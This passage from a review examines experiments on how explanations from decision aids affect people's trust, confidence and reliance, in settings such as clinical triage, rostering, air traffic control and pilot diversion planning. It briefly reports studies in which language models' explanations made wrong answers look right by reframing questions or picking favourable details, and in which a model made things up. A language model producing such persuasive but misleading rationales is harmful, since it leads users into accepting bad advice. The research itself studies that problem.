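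Everyone saw the explained cases last, so practice, rather than the explanation, could account for the faster agreements. Practice would not account for the slower disagreements, but the choice of patients might. The tool was wrong about one patient in each set of five, and a rough calculation from the published percentages suggests that about half the disagreements in each set concerned that patient. If the one in the explained set needed more thought, disagreements would have been slower in that set even if the explanation had no effect.

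In both cases, the tool recommended discharging a patient who needed to stay in hospital because of cancer treatment. With only the score, 15 of the 23 participants accepted the wrong advice about Daniel. With the explanation, 11 accepted the wrong advice about Christine. The explanation may have helped, but the difference is only four participants, and the two cases involved different patients.

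The explanation also charted only the inputs that CORONET used, a limitation that would affect many real tools. CORONET assesses only the severity of COVID-19, so its errors came from ignoring other emergencies. Users could learn this from the chart only if they noticed what was missing. Of the 23 participants, 13 reported that the explanation had not changed their understanding of when and why the tool goes wrong, and four reported that they understood this less well than before.

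### Seven forms of explanation for everyday questions

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) at the Georgia Institute of Technology compared more kinds of explanation than either medical study did. They recruited 286 people online and gave them 14 multiple-choice questions about imaginary people's preferences and actions. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question and was wrong on five of them. Each participant saw one of seven kinds of explanation or none, and learned the right answer after every question.

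At the end, participants completed a 30-item questionnaire about how understandable and useful the explanations were. Scores could range from 30 to 210.

| Explanation | What participants saw | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The second-likeliest answer and what would have to change to make it the likeliest | 177 |
| Case-based | Three similar situations and their answers | 172 |
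| Templated language | A sentence naming the most relevant fact | 170 |
| Feature importance | A relevance score for each fact | 167 |
| Crowd-sourced | The percentage of experts who chose each answer | 166 |
| Decision tree | A flow chart with three true-or-false checks | 164 |
| None | Only the suggested answer | 158 |
| Probability scores | The probability of each answer | 145 |

Participants rated probability scores reliably lower than every other kind of explanation, and only counterfactuals scored reliably higher than no explanation. But the kind of explanation had no reliable effect on accuracy, completion time, trust, or how often people accepted right or wrong suggestions. Across all participants, ratings correlated more strongly with trust (0.56) than with accuracy (0.15).

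The lack of an effect on decisions is weaker evidence than the total of 286 participants suggests. With about 36 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more between any two groups. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves and made each one support the suggested answer, even when that answer was wrong, so participants had to rely on their own knowledge of the subject to notice errors.

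The low rating for probability scores may partly reflect how Silva and colleagues presented them. The crowd-sourced explanation also gave percentages for the answers, but in a sentence that attributed them to experts, and it scored 21 points higher. People may find it easier to understand that most experts chose an answer than that a system gives it a high probability.

None of these three studies measured workload with ratings or a second task. Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) measured workload, performance, trust, preference and situation awareness when they compared types of explanation in a simulator, in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task*. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* reports that more advanced explanations of spacecraft fault diagnoses were particularly helpful when the diagnosis was uncertain.

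### Describing a problem or prescribing a solution

An explanation can describe a problem and leave the user to solve it, or it can also propose a solution. O'Callahan, Sitters and colleagues (2026), in *Describe or Direct?*, compared the two in a staff-rostering task for medical imaging departments. Twenty final-year students used software that could not produce a workable roster because some requirements conflicted. They had to find and remove the conflict.

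A language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned the software's output into text. The researchers told it to write either a descriptive explanation, which described the problem without suggesting a solution, or a prescriptive one, which proposed ways to solve it. A descriptive explanation might state that nobody qualified is free on Tuesday night, while a prescriptive one might suggest moving a particular person to that shift. The two kinds alternated from one problem to the next, and half the students started with each. Students could ask for a new explanation at any time.

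| | Descriptive | Prescriptive | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed solutions (mean) | 4.1 | 3.1 | No |
| Time per problem (mean) | 358 s | 274 s | No |
| Explanations generated (median) | 2.0 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Trust, average of five ratings (median) | 3.4 | 3.6 | Yes |

Students preferred the prescriptive explanations, trusted them slightly more and asked for fewer new ones. With them, students also tended to finish faster and fail less often, but with only 20 students these differences could be due to chance. The study had no condition without explanations, so it cannot show whether either kind was better than none.

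The comparison is also confounded, because the prescriptive text recommended a solution and the descriptive text did not. Students may have asked for fewer new explanations simply because they had something to try. The result supports giving novices a suggested action, but it doesn't show how best to explain one.

In group discussions, students reported that the model sometimes made things up and that when it offered several solutions, one was usually incorrect. The researchers did not check the model's output or count how often students followed bad suggestions, so the study cannot measure over-reliance. One student in effect used the prescriptive explanations as descriptive ones, deciding to look only at the areas the tool mentioned and ignore its specific suggestions, and reported trusting the tool more after that.

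Students could easily catch many errors because the software showed whether each attempted roster worked. A bad suggestion usually wasted some of a student's time, whereas a clinician who prescribes the wrong antidepressant may not find out for weeks, and a controller may find out too late. Some bad suggestions, such as those that treated a member of staff unfairly, could still have passed the software's test. Students did hesitate over these, possibly because the imaginary staff had realistic names and duties.

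### Written rationales from language models

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) shows more clearly how a written rationale changes people's response to a recommendation, although it concerns innovation funding rather than safety-critical work. In this field experiment, 72 experts and 156 other screeners assessed entries to a social-innovation competition run by MIT Solve. Some worked alone, while others received a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, with or without a written rationale.

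*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a 2025 conference paper, covers 3,002 decisions about 48 entries. Screeners who received AI recommendations, with or without a rationale, made better decisions than those working alone. Adding the rationale made screeners more likely to follow the recommendation but did not improve their decisions. Rationales had more influence when they were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria, which suggests that screeners took a coherent text as a sign of sound judgement.

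*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a later version of the research, reports that recommendations alone brought screeners closer to the judgement of an expert panel, but recommendations with rationales did not. Explained advice was no better than unexplained advice in either version, and it was better than no advice only in the earlier one.

The rationale's effect on overall agreement was probably small. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account of the later version by the consultancy Okoone, reports about 75% agreement with or without a rationale, compared with 54% for people working alone. The main difference was in recommendations to reject. With a rationale, screeners advanced fewer entries that the experts would have rejected, but they also rejected considerably more that the experts wanted to advance. The rationale seems to have made screeners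 more willing to reject entries without making them better at telling good ones from bad.

In a competition, the extra rejections may mean losing a promising idea, but a safety inspector might accept them in return for missing fewer faults. The standard of accuracy is also less firm than in the vehicle experiments described earlier, because nobody yet knows which innovations will succeed, and a "wrong" decision here means one that differed from the opinion of four experts.

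*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) reports that when researchers asked language models to explain incorrect answers, the explanations made those answers look right to people and other models. The models often reframed the question or selected details that favoured the wrong answer. The researchers did not test whether an uninformative explanation would also have made the answers more convincing, so part of the effect may have come from the presence of text, whatever it said.

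Similar concerns exist in medicine. A *Nature Medicine* study of primary care physicians and people without clinical training indicated that adding explanations to AI recommendations might do more harm than good in some situations, according to *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, August 2026).

### Which content helps people notice wrong advice?

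None of these experiments identified a type of explanation content that reliably helps people reject wrong recommendations. Jacobs and colleagues and Silva and colleagues came closest to testing this directly, because they combined several kinds of explanation with right and wrong advice. But each clinician in the antidepressant experiment saw only one wrong recommendation with each kind of explanation, and the published scores measure how good the chosen drug was, not whether the clinician rejected the recommended one. Silva and colleagues measured acceptance of wrong suggestions, but only with explanations that supported the error. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) addresses the same problem for language models, whose users may have to judge an answer from the model's own account of its reasoning.

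An explanation can expose an error only if it includes something that conflicts with what the user knows or can check. In one of the antidepressant cases, the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine, a poor choice because the patient had heart disease caused by high blood pressure. A feature-based explanation could list four true facts about this patient without mentioning the conflict, and those facts might make the recommendation seem well founded. A prescribing rule could reveal the conflict, because the experts' rules included reasons to avoid particular drugs.

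Clinicians given wrong advice did score higher when the explanation gave prescribing rules than when it gave patient features, but this difference could easily be due to chance. If each clinician saw one wrong recommendation with each type of explanation, reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take roughly 250 to 500 clinicians, depending on how consistent each person's scores were. Fewer clinicians would be needed if each saw more wrong recommendations.

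Explanations probably need different content to reveal different kinds of error. CORONET's mistakes came from factors outside its scope, so a more detailed account of its calculation would not have revealed them. A short statement that the score ignores complications of cancer treatment might have helped users notice them, but the researchers did not test one. If a system has misread an input, users need to see the value it used and compare it with the original data. The students in Tatasciore and colleagues' vehicle experiment still missed many errors they could have found this way.

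Researchers could test this directly by giving people the same wrong recommendation with explanations of equal length, varying only whether the explanation contained a clue to the error. For example, some clinicians would see venlafaxine recommended with a rule about blood pressure, and others with a rule about sleep. Repeating this with several kinds of error, and with correct recommendations mixed in, would show whether the clue helped people reject bad advice or just made them suspicious of all advice.

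## Experiments on users' confidence in their own decisions

People compare a recommendation with their own view of the case. Whatever they think of the aid, they may reject good advice because they are confident in their own judgment, or accept bad advice because they are unsure of it. An explanation can affect their confidence in their own judgment or in the recommendation.

### Trust against self-confidence

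In papers published in 1992 and 1994, the human-factors researchers John Lee and Neville Moray developed the best-known account of how trust and self-confidence affect operators' use of automation. They found that operators tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job by hand, and to work manually when it does not.

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a doctoral thesis that Moray supervised, describes four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could leave three controllers on automatic or take over by hand, and they rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control.

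In the first experiment, faults in the plant affected trust over several trials, not all at once. In the second, trust and self-confidence together matched the way operators divided the work. Lee fitted a time-series model, which predicts each value partly from earlier ones. In simplified form, a model of this kind looks like this:

use of automation now = *a* × earlier use + *b* × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias

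Lee's model accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in the use of the three controllers. Some of that fit comes from the personal biases, so the gap between trust and self-confidence explains less than this. The third experiment gave similar results with different faults, and the biases corresponded to people's general attitudes to automation. In the fourth, operators checked automation more often when they distrusted it, which suggests explanations that raise trust may also reduce checking.

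The account describes a tendency, and other things also affect what people do. Lee and See point out in their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, that an operator who trusts an automatic controller may still not use it if there is no time to switch it on or doing so takes more effort than it saves.

### What an explanation could change

Lee's operators chose who would control a process, while someone with a recommendation chooses between two answers to one case. The same reasoning can be applied by supposing that people accept a recommendation when they trust it more than they trust their own answer. Call the difference the gap. If gaps vary from case to case along a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, then:

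d′ = (average gap for right advice − average gap for wrong advice) ÷ σ

c = −(average gap for right advice + average gap for wrong advice) ÷ 2σ

Suppose σ is 10 points and the average gap without an explanation is 10 points for right advice and zero for wrong advice. The table shows the effects of five-point changes.

| Effect of the explanation | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
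|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 |
| Raises trust in all advice | 93% | 69% | 1 | −1.0 |
| Raises self-confidence in all cases | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |
| Raises both in all cases | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 |
| Raises trust in right advice and lowers it in wrong advice | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |

An explanation that raises only trust in the aid or only self-confidence across the board changes how readily people accept advice, but not how well they tell right advice from wrong. If it raises both equally, people feel surer of themselves and of the aid but make the same decisions. This may be what happened in studies that find higher confidence but unchanged agreement.

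### One-step and two-step workflows

In a one-step workflow, people see the recommendation before making their only decision, while in a two-step workflow they commit to their own answer, then see the recommendation and make a final decision. The two-step workflow forces people to think about the case before the aid can influence them, so it might reduce over-reliance. But it takes longer, and people who have committed to an answer may defend it against good advice.

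Spillner and colleagues cite three earlier comparisons that favoured the two-step workflow. In one, veterinary radiologists were less likely to agree with an AI system if they had first recorded their own reading. The other two studies compared the two-step workflow with a one-step workflow that included an explanation. One found that two steps led to better decisions, and the other found less over-reliance and lower reported trust with two steps. This comparison does not show how workflow and explanations affect each other.

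In their 2026 experiment, Spillner and colleagues asked 298 people to predict whether students would graduate or drop out, using a one-step or two-step workflow, with or without explanations. The two-step workflow increased over-reliance. The researchers report a coefficient of 0.46 on a log-odds scale, which would normally mean that the odds of accepting wrong advice were about 1.6 times as high. If 40% of people accepted wrong advice in the one-step workflow, about 51% would accept it in the two-step one. Overall agreement also rose slightly, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Explanations had no significant effect on agreement or over-reliance in either workflow.

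The researchers suggest that people who had already spent time on a first answer were more open to the aid's advice. Alternatively, answering alone may have shown people how unsure they were, lowering their self-confidence and making the advice more attractive. The experiment cannot test this because it did not measure confidence.

The over-reliance rate also includes mistakes that the aid did not cause. In the two-step groups, 67% of first answers were right. If that was also true of the four cases with wrong advice, people would have already chosen the wrong answer about 33% of the time. They switched to the aid's answer in about 35% of all disagreements, and applying that rate to the 67% of first answers that were right would add 23 percentage points. On this rough estimate, people accepted wrong advice 56% of the time, but the advice changed their answer in fewer than half of those cases.

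The workflow did change how explanations affected reported trust, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | One-step | Two-step |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| Explanation | 3.09 | 3.34 |

Trust was lower with explanations in the one-step workflow and higher with them in the two-step workflow. The differences were small, but the interaction was statistically reliable. This interaction may help explain why studies disagree about whether explanations increase trust, since they often use different workflows.

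Participants also rated their knowledge of the subject. Those who rated it higher trusted the aid more but relied on it about as much as the others did. This is compatible with Lee and Moray's account if knowledge raised trust and self-confidence by similar amounts. However, participants rated their knowledge after finishing all 15 cases, so the ratings may partly reflect how easy they found the task.

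Agreement rates from different workflows are therefore hard to compare. The uninhabited-vehicle experiments used one step, while the drone-security and loan experiments used two. Spillner and colleagues suggest using two steps to study how people's judgement complements an aid's, and one step in many finished products. Their result came from an imaginary university job with only four wrong recommendations, so it is limited evidence for choosing a workflow in a hospital or control room.

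### Task context or an explanation

Designers can also support users' own judgement by showing them more about the situation instead of explaining the aid's reasoning. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared the two approaches in an experiment with 180 people in the United States, who played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars.

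In each of ten missions, participants saw six charts of a probe's planned landing, covering things such as heating and acceleration. They decided whether to go ahead or abort, saw the recommendation of an "AI Mission Computer", and then made a final decision. The recommendations were right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions. There were four groups:

- One group saw only the charts and the recommendation.
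- A second group first saw three screens of context, covering navigation, the weather and the angle of entry into the atmosphere. They judged whether conditions were safe and then saw the computer's own judgement of the conditions, which was always right.
- A third group saw a one-sentence explanation with the recommendation, naming the charts that supported it.
- The last group had both the context and the explanation.

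People made the right final decision on about 80% of missions when they had context, an explanation or both, and on about 70% when they had neither. Overall agreement did not differ significantly between the groups. It tended to rise when the computer was right and fall when the computer was wrong, so the changes partly cancelled out.

Srivastava and Feigh conclude that context reduced over-reliance, because people who had only the explanation switched to the computer's answer slightly more often after disagreeing with it. The evidence for this is weak. The measure combines switches to wrong advice with switches to correct advice, which are improvements. The statistical test also covers all four groups at once, and its printed p-value (below 0.0001) does not match its F-value of 3.47, which gives p ≈ 0.02.

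Context and explanations both increased mental demand compared with having neither. Effort and frustration also rose a little, but not significantly. People took longer when they had more information, though most of the extra time came from a separate instruction to mark each chart as good, bad or uncertain, which some participants in every group received.

The claim that both methods raised confidence is based on the performance subscale of the NASA-TLX, on which people rated their own success slightly higher. This difference was not significant, and the item measures satisfaction with a whole session, not confidence in a decision. If people did feel more successful, they had some reason to, because they made about one more correct decision in every ten.

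The comparison has two other weaknesses. The data for the first two groups came from earlier experiments, so the groups may have differed in ways unrelated to the displays. The context group also received extra advice about the conditions, which was always correct. Even so, the result fits the idea that people can catch errors when they can see what causes them, because this computer failed in certain weather and the context screens showed the weather.

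### When users are unsure and the system is confident

Lee and Moray's account implies that advice should influence people most when they doubt themselves and have reason to trust the aid. *Why not both?* (2025) describes a test of this with 112 people recruited online (the abstract gives 120). Participants used eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to judge whether that person earned more than $100,000 a year. They gave a first answer and rated their confidence in it, then saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer.

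The researchers chose the 16 cases so that people would find half of them easy and half hard. Within each half, the model's confidence was high for half the cases and low for the rest. The model was right in 75% of cases, about as often as participants working without it. One group saw only the prediction. A second also saw the model's confidence, and a third also saw its success rate for each of the two income groups. The fourth group saw all this plus charts showing which facts influenced the prediction and which most influenced the model's predictions overall.

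Advice mainly helped when people were unsure and the model was confident. In those cases, accuracy rose significantly in three of the four groups, all except the one that saw success rates without explanations. Lee and Moray's account predicts this benefit, although people also had more room to improve on cases they found hard. When both people and the model were confident, accuracy fell slightly in the group with explanations, which may be a sign of over-reliance.

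When people were confident in their own decisions, they rated their reliance on the model 13% lower than when they were unsure, but their trust in its prediction was 7% higher. This is probably because they trusted a model that agreed with them on easy cases but did not need its help there. A questionnaire about trust alone would not have shown the drop in reliance.

Adding explanations improved people's understanding of the model but did not make their final decisions more accurate than showing the model's confidence alone. In a test at the end, 64% of people who had seen explanations could identify the fact that mattered most in a particular prediction, and nobody in the other groups could. They were also better at predicting the model's output and working out what would change it, but no better at spotting its errors, though only two questions tested this. People in the explanation group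 had also passed a short quiz on reading the charts, which the other groups did not take, so some of their advantage may come from selecting more careful participants.

The success rates may have misled people. The paper defines them as recall, the share of people in an income group whom the model identified correctly, but also discusses them as if they were the share of predictions that were right. These can differ a great deal. Suppose the model assesses 100 people from each income group. It identifies 91 of the lower earners, which matches the displayed rate of 91%. To be right 75% of the time overall, it must identify 59 of the higher earners. Its predictions then look like this:

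| Prediction | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $100,000 | 91 | 41 | 69% |
| More than $100,000 | 59 | 9 | 87% |

The "more than" predictions would be more reliable, although their displayed rate was lower. When people were unsure and the model was confident, those who saw the rates switched to the model's answer in 89% of disagreements where it predicted "less than" and 41% where it predicted "more than". Across all cases, their switches led to the right answer 58% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw only the model's confidence. The actual errors in the 16 cases may not have matched the displayed rates exactly, but the rates, though true, could have led people to favour the less reliable predictions.

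### Diagnosing spacecraft faults

Two experiments with Daphne, an AI agent that helps diagnose spacecraft faults, measured confidence in a time-critical setting. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) divided 30 people into three groups and gave each group an agent with high, medium or low accuracy. Each person did one session with explanations and one without.

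People performed better when they were given explanations, and they reported more trust, awareness of the situation and confidence in their answers. The agent's accuracy affected their performance, workload and confidence. It had no detectable effect on their trust, but with about ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed one.

*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* compares basic and advanced explanations. The basic ones described in words how likely each diagnosis was, while the advanced ones gave numbers and a detailed justification. Each participant used both, in separate sessions that mixed clear and uncertain faults.

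Uncertain faults led to worse results on every measure, including performance and confidence. Lower confidence is appropriate when a diagnosis is more likely to be wrong. The advanced explanations improved performance most when faults were uncertain, perhaps because people had little need for reasons when one diagnosis clearly stood out. The experiment always presented numbers and justifications together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

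### Uncertainty and advice in nurse scheduling

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit among hospital staff. The study tested a planning tool with 12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses. Participants used forecasts of staffing needs and absences, and later decided whether to accept suggested changes to a shift plan.

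The forecasts came in three versions. The first was a plain line, the second added a shaded band for the range of likely values, and the third also showed how last month's forecasts had compared with what happened. Participants answered questions by picking days from the chart. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of chosen days that were correct with the share of correct days that were chosen.

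| | Line only | Line and band | Band and past results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which days need action? | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| When is the care forecast least uncertain? | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| When is the absence forecast most uncertain? | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Decision confidence (1 to 7) | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |

Staff could easily find the days that needed action but often misread the band showing the forecast's uncertainty. A wide band means an uncertain forecast, but many people looked for the band's highest or lowest point instead of its width. A short note on how to read the band did not fix this. Some who understood it still did not know how to act on it, although one planner suggested keeping spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict.

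Confidence was significantly lower with the band than with the line alone. Some loss of confidence could be appropriate, because the line alone did not show that the forecasts might be wrong. But people who misread the band could not have known on which days to be less confident, so confusion probably explains much of the fall. Confidence partly recovered in the version with past results, but the increase was not significant, and that version always came last, when people had had more practice.

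For the shift-plan changes, each participant saw six suggestions with explanations and six without. The explanations were very short, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Most comments about explanations were positive (32 of 49), and several participants said they were more willing to act on explained advice. Yet participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and their average confidence in their decisions was 5.75 with explanations and 5.69 without. With 16 participants, the study could reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, but these averages are almost identical.

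Eye tracking showed that all but three participants looked at the explanations. The typical share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 19% to 24%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71% to 64%. Rollwagen and colleagues see this as a sign that explanations replaced some checking of the plan. They may be right, but time spent reading the extra text would lower the plan's share even if people checked it just as much. The number of seconds spent on the plan did not fall reliably.

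More confident planners accepted fewer suggestions, as Lee and Moray's account would predict. However, the planners rated their confidence once after each set of suggestions, so their confidence may have resulted from their decisions. The study also did not classify the suggestions as right or wrong, so it cannot show whether the confident planners were rejecting good suggestions or bad ones.

### Higher confidence and better-calibrated confidence

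Lee and See describe mismatches between trust and an aid's abilities in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity (how far trust attaches to a particular part of the aid). Calibration and resolution apply equally well to confidence. Calibration is whether the level of confidence is right, and resolution is how finely a person's judgement distinguishes better from worse performance. An explanation that makes people 10 points surer of every decision could improve calibration if they were underconfident, but it would not improve resolution, so it would not help them find the decisions that need a second look.

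To detect either improvement, a study needs confidence ratings for final decisions and a record of which decisions were right. Most of these experiments fall short of that:

| Experiment | Confidence rating | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Spillner and colleagues | None, only self-rated knowledge | Nothing about calibration |
| Srivastava and Feigh | One rating of own success, at the end | Whether groups that felt more successful were more accurate |
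| *Why not both?* | Each first answer, before the advice | Calibration before the advice, but not any change after it |
| Rollwagen and colleagues | One rating for each display | Whether more confident people read the forecasts better |

In the nurse-scheduling study, confidence had no significant relationship with how well people read the forecasts. The two spacecraft experiments give a better indication of whether confidence was justified, because they measured both confidence and correct diagnoses. Explanations raised the averages of both in Dutta and colleagues' study, but people may still have become more overconfident if their confidence rose by more than their accuracy.

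The antidepressant experiment described earlier had the most suitable design. The clinicians were about as confident in their worst choices as in their best.

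## Studies with air traffic controllers, pilots and ship's navigators

An experienced controller who sees two aircraft converging often has a plan before any advice appears, and the advice either matches that plan or conflicts with it. A student who learned the task an hour ago has no such plan, so experiments with professionals can show how explanations affect people with established habits. But professionals are hard to recruit, and the studies below had only 12 to 34 participants each.

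### Advice that matches the controller's own habits

Strategic conformance is the match between how an aid appears to solve a problem and how its user would solve it. Westin and colleagues describe an earlier test of it in the MUFASA project. Sixteen controllers received advice that was a disguised replay of their own earlier solutions. They accepted it more often than advice that didn't match their solutions, agreed with it more and responded to it faster.

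The 2022 experiment by Westin and colleagues, part of a European project called MAHALO, tested conformance and explanations together. The researchers expected explanations to help most when the advice differed from what the controller would have done. Thirty-four controllers took part, and faulty data from two of them left 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden, with an average of about 21 and 17 years' experience. The experiment had three stages:

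1. Each controller solved 36 conflicts by hand, made up of six traffic situations repeated six times.
2. The researchers used these solutions to prepare "personal" advice, which copied the controller's own habits, and "group" advice, which copied the habits of the whole sample. They also prepared "optimised" advice, which ignored both and aimed to keep the aircraft apart with little detour.
3. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic. When two aircraft converged, it recommended a new heading for one of them. Controllers could accept the advice, alter it or, in Sweden only, reject it.

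Each kind of advice appeared with three displays. The simplest showed the new heading as a line. The second added a solution space diagram, and the third also added text that included the target distance between the aircraft as they passed. Every controller saw all nine combinations in two of the traffic situations, A and B.

The displays had no reliable overall effect on acceptance, agreement ratings, workload or response time. If anything, controllers responded slightly less favourably when they had more information. The kind of advice mattered more, but its effects varied:

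| | Most often accepted unchanged | Highest agreement ratings | Rated most like own solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, situation A | Optimised | Optimised | Optimised |
| Italy, situation B | No reliable difference | Depended on the display | No reliable difference |
| Sweden, situation A | Personal | Personal and optimised | Personal and optimised |
| Sweden, situation B | Personal and group | Personal and group | Personal and group |

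Workload ratings differed in only one of the four cases. In situation B in Italy, they rose as the advice moved further from the controller's habits (p = 0.044), although no two kinds of advice had reliably different ratings. Response times differed only in situation A in Sweden, where controllers responded faster to personal advice than to group advice.

In situation A, the Italian controllers preferred the optimised advice, but they also rated it as more like their own solutions than the "personal" advice. Their preference therefore may not count against conformance, because the personal advice may have been a poor copy of their solutions. The researchers had only six solutions per controller for each situation, too few for machine learning, so they looked for patterns in each person's solutions. Most controllers varied across their own solutions in which aircraft they turned, in which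 direction and how far apart they kept the two.

In all three cases with a clear preference, controllers gave their highest agreement ratings to the advice they rated most similar to their own solution. This supports the idea of conformance better than the results for "personal" advice do. However, controllers gave both ratings during the same pause, so they may have rated some advice as more similar because they liked it.

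The optimised advice also differed between the two countries. In Italy it came after about 20 seconds, with a target gap of around 7 nautical miles. In Sweden it came after more than a minute and a half, with a target gap of about 10.5 nautical miles. The opposite preferences in the two countries may therefore be due more to differences in the advice than to differences between the controllers.

### Why an explanation can make advice less acceptable

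Westin and colleagues compared controllers whose usual gap between aircraft was close to that of the optimised advice with those whose usual gap was further from it. Controllers closer to the advice generally responded more favourably, and more information either improved their response or made no difference. Those further from it generally responded less favourably as the display showed more information.

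In situation B in Italy, the typical closer controller with the fullest display left the advised gap unchanged, while the typical farther controller altered it by 2.6 nautical miles. In situation A, however, the farther controllers gave the optimised advice higher agreement ratings than the closer controllers did when both groups saw only a line. With the full explanation, the closer controllers gave the higher ratings, although this second difference could be due to chance.

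These comparisons are exploratory. There were 84 (seven measures, three displays and four cases), so about four would have appeared significant by chance. Eleven appeared significant, and ten of those favoured the closer group, which suggests a real pattern even though the groups had only seven or nine people each.

The pattern makes sense because a conflict between two aircraft usually has many safe solutions. Suppose a controller likes to leave seven miles between aircraft and the aid recommends a turn that leaves ten. The turn looks reasonable when it is shown only as a line on the screen. When text gives the intended gap, the controller can see that the aircraft will fly further than necessary and reduces the turn. The explanation has improved the controller's understanding of the advice but lowered acceptance. Westin and colleagues conclude that designers should use transparency to improve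 understanding, whether or not it also increases agreement.

Matching a recommendation to the controller's own solution may therefore affect acceptance more than explaining it does. Controllers can recognise their own solution almost at once and have little to evaluate, whereas an explanation of an unfamiliar solution gives them more to assess and may confirm that they would have done it differently. The MAHALO results are too mixed to establish this on their own, but the earlier replay experiment also supports it.

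Controllers readily accept advice that matches their own habits, but an aid that gives such advice will repeat their bad habits too, and its agreement provides little independent evidence that a plan is safe. Matching suits problems with several good answers better than problems with one. None of the three kinds of advice in this experiment was designed to be wrong, so the results show which advice controllers liked but not whether they could recognise a mistake.

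### Lower brain-measured workload with a heatmap

In the 2026 experiment by Cartocci and colleagues, described earlier, controllers received a computed solution with or without a heatmap of the alternatives. The participants were 11 experts and 10 students. The experts had an average of 15 years' operational experience, and most were instructors at France's civil aviation school in Toulouse, where the students were in the last stage of training. Participants practised with each display in one scenario, and the researchers analysed data from a second.

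An EEG-based workload index was lower with the heatmap (p = 0.034), by a similar amount for experts and students. The display accounted for less than 2% of the total variation in the index, mainly because the index varied far more between people than between displays for the same person. The difference within each person was moderate, at about half a standard deviation. The heatmap lowered the index even though it put considerably more on the screen. It may have saved controllers from working out for themselves which other turns were safe.

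In the questionnaires, participants were slightly more willing to use the aid when it had a heatmap (p = 0.048), but they did not expect it to improve their work any more than the plain version would. Students scored higher than experts on both questions. The heatmap did not raise willingness reliably more in one group than in the other, though with 21 participants the test could easily have missed a difference. In interviews, the experts favoured the plain version and worried that a heatmap would clutter the radar display and hide important information.

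The published results include neither self-rated workload nor the speed and accuracy of decisions. Participants thought the plain solution was quicker to use, but the EEG index was lower for the heatmap. This could be because the heatmap was easy to read but took time. The index could also have been lower because participants checked less for themselves. Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that, without performance data, they cannot say whether the lower index would mean better work.

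The interviews also suggest why conformance matters to experts. Experienced controllers said that the algorithm did not fully capture their strategies, such as sharing the penalties of a solution among several flights. Such a mismatch can lead experts to reject the aid. Some controllers wanted an aid that would learn their individual style. Some, especially students, began to doubt their own solution when the algorithm proposed a different one.

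Participants considered the heatmap more valuable for training and planning than for live control. They also thought any such aid would be more useful for conflicts involving several aircraft than for simple conflicts between two. MAHALO tested only two-aircraft conflicts, where controllers may have had the least need for an explanation. Cartocci and colleagues also expect needs to differ between jobs, because tower controllers have to act immediately and need very short explanations, while en-route controllers, who manage aircraft between airports, have more time to explore alternatives.

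### Pilots and an emergency landing planner

NASA's Emergency Landing Planner recommends where to land when an aircraft has to divert. In an earlier simulator study of the planner, many pilots preferred long runways even when shorter ones had better weather and wind, and those who made poor choices for this reason tended to crash. This suggested that pilots needed a clearer view of the risks.

Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, tested three displays with 12 commercial pilots. The basic display showed the weather, runway details, airport facilities and a map of the route for each possible diversion. The second added the planner's estimate of the chance of landing successfully on the first attempt. The third also gave reasons for each stage of the flight, such as a crosswind too strong for a safe landing. Pilots worked through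 six scenarios on slides, with no time limit. They rated the safety of each option, then ranked them from best to worst.

Pilots trusted the planner more when the display included reasons than when they used the basic display. Their safety ratings were also closer to the planner's, and all 12 preferred the display with reasons. One said it "helped me catch something that I would have otherwise missed."

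The basic display, however, did not show a recommendation. It listed the options in random order and left out the planner's assessment of them, so comparing it with the fullest display measures the effect of getting advice as well as the effect of having it explained. Pilots could also agree with the planner's safety ratings just by copying them, because the two fuller displays showed those ratings on the same five-step scale, from "excellent" to "unacceptable", that the pilots used. The fairest test of the reasons is the comparison between the second and third displays, which showed no reliable difference in trust or in safety ratings.

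The rankings are more informative because in half the scenarios the planner lacked information the pilot had, for example about a passenger's medical emergency, which made agreement with the planner less desirable. The table shows the average correlation between the pilots' rankings and the planner's, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

| | Basic display | With landing chance | With landing chance and reasons |
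|---|---|---|---|
| Planner had all the relevant information | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
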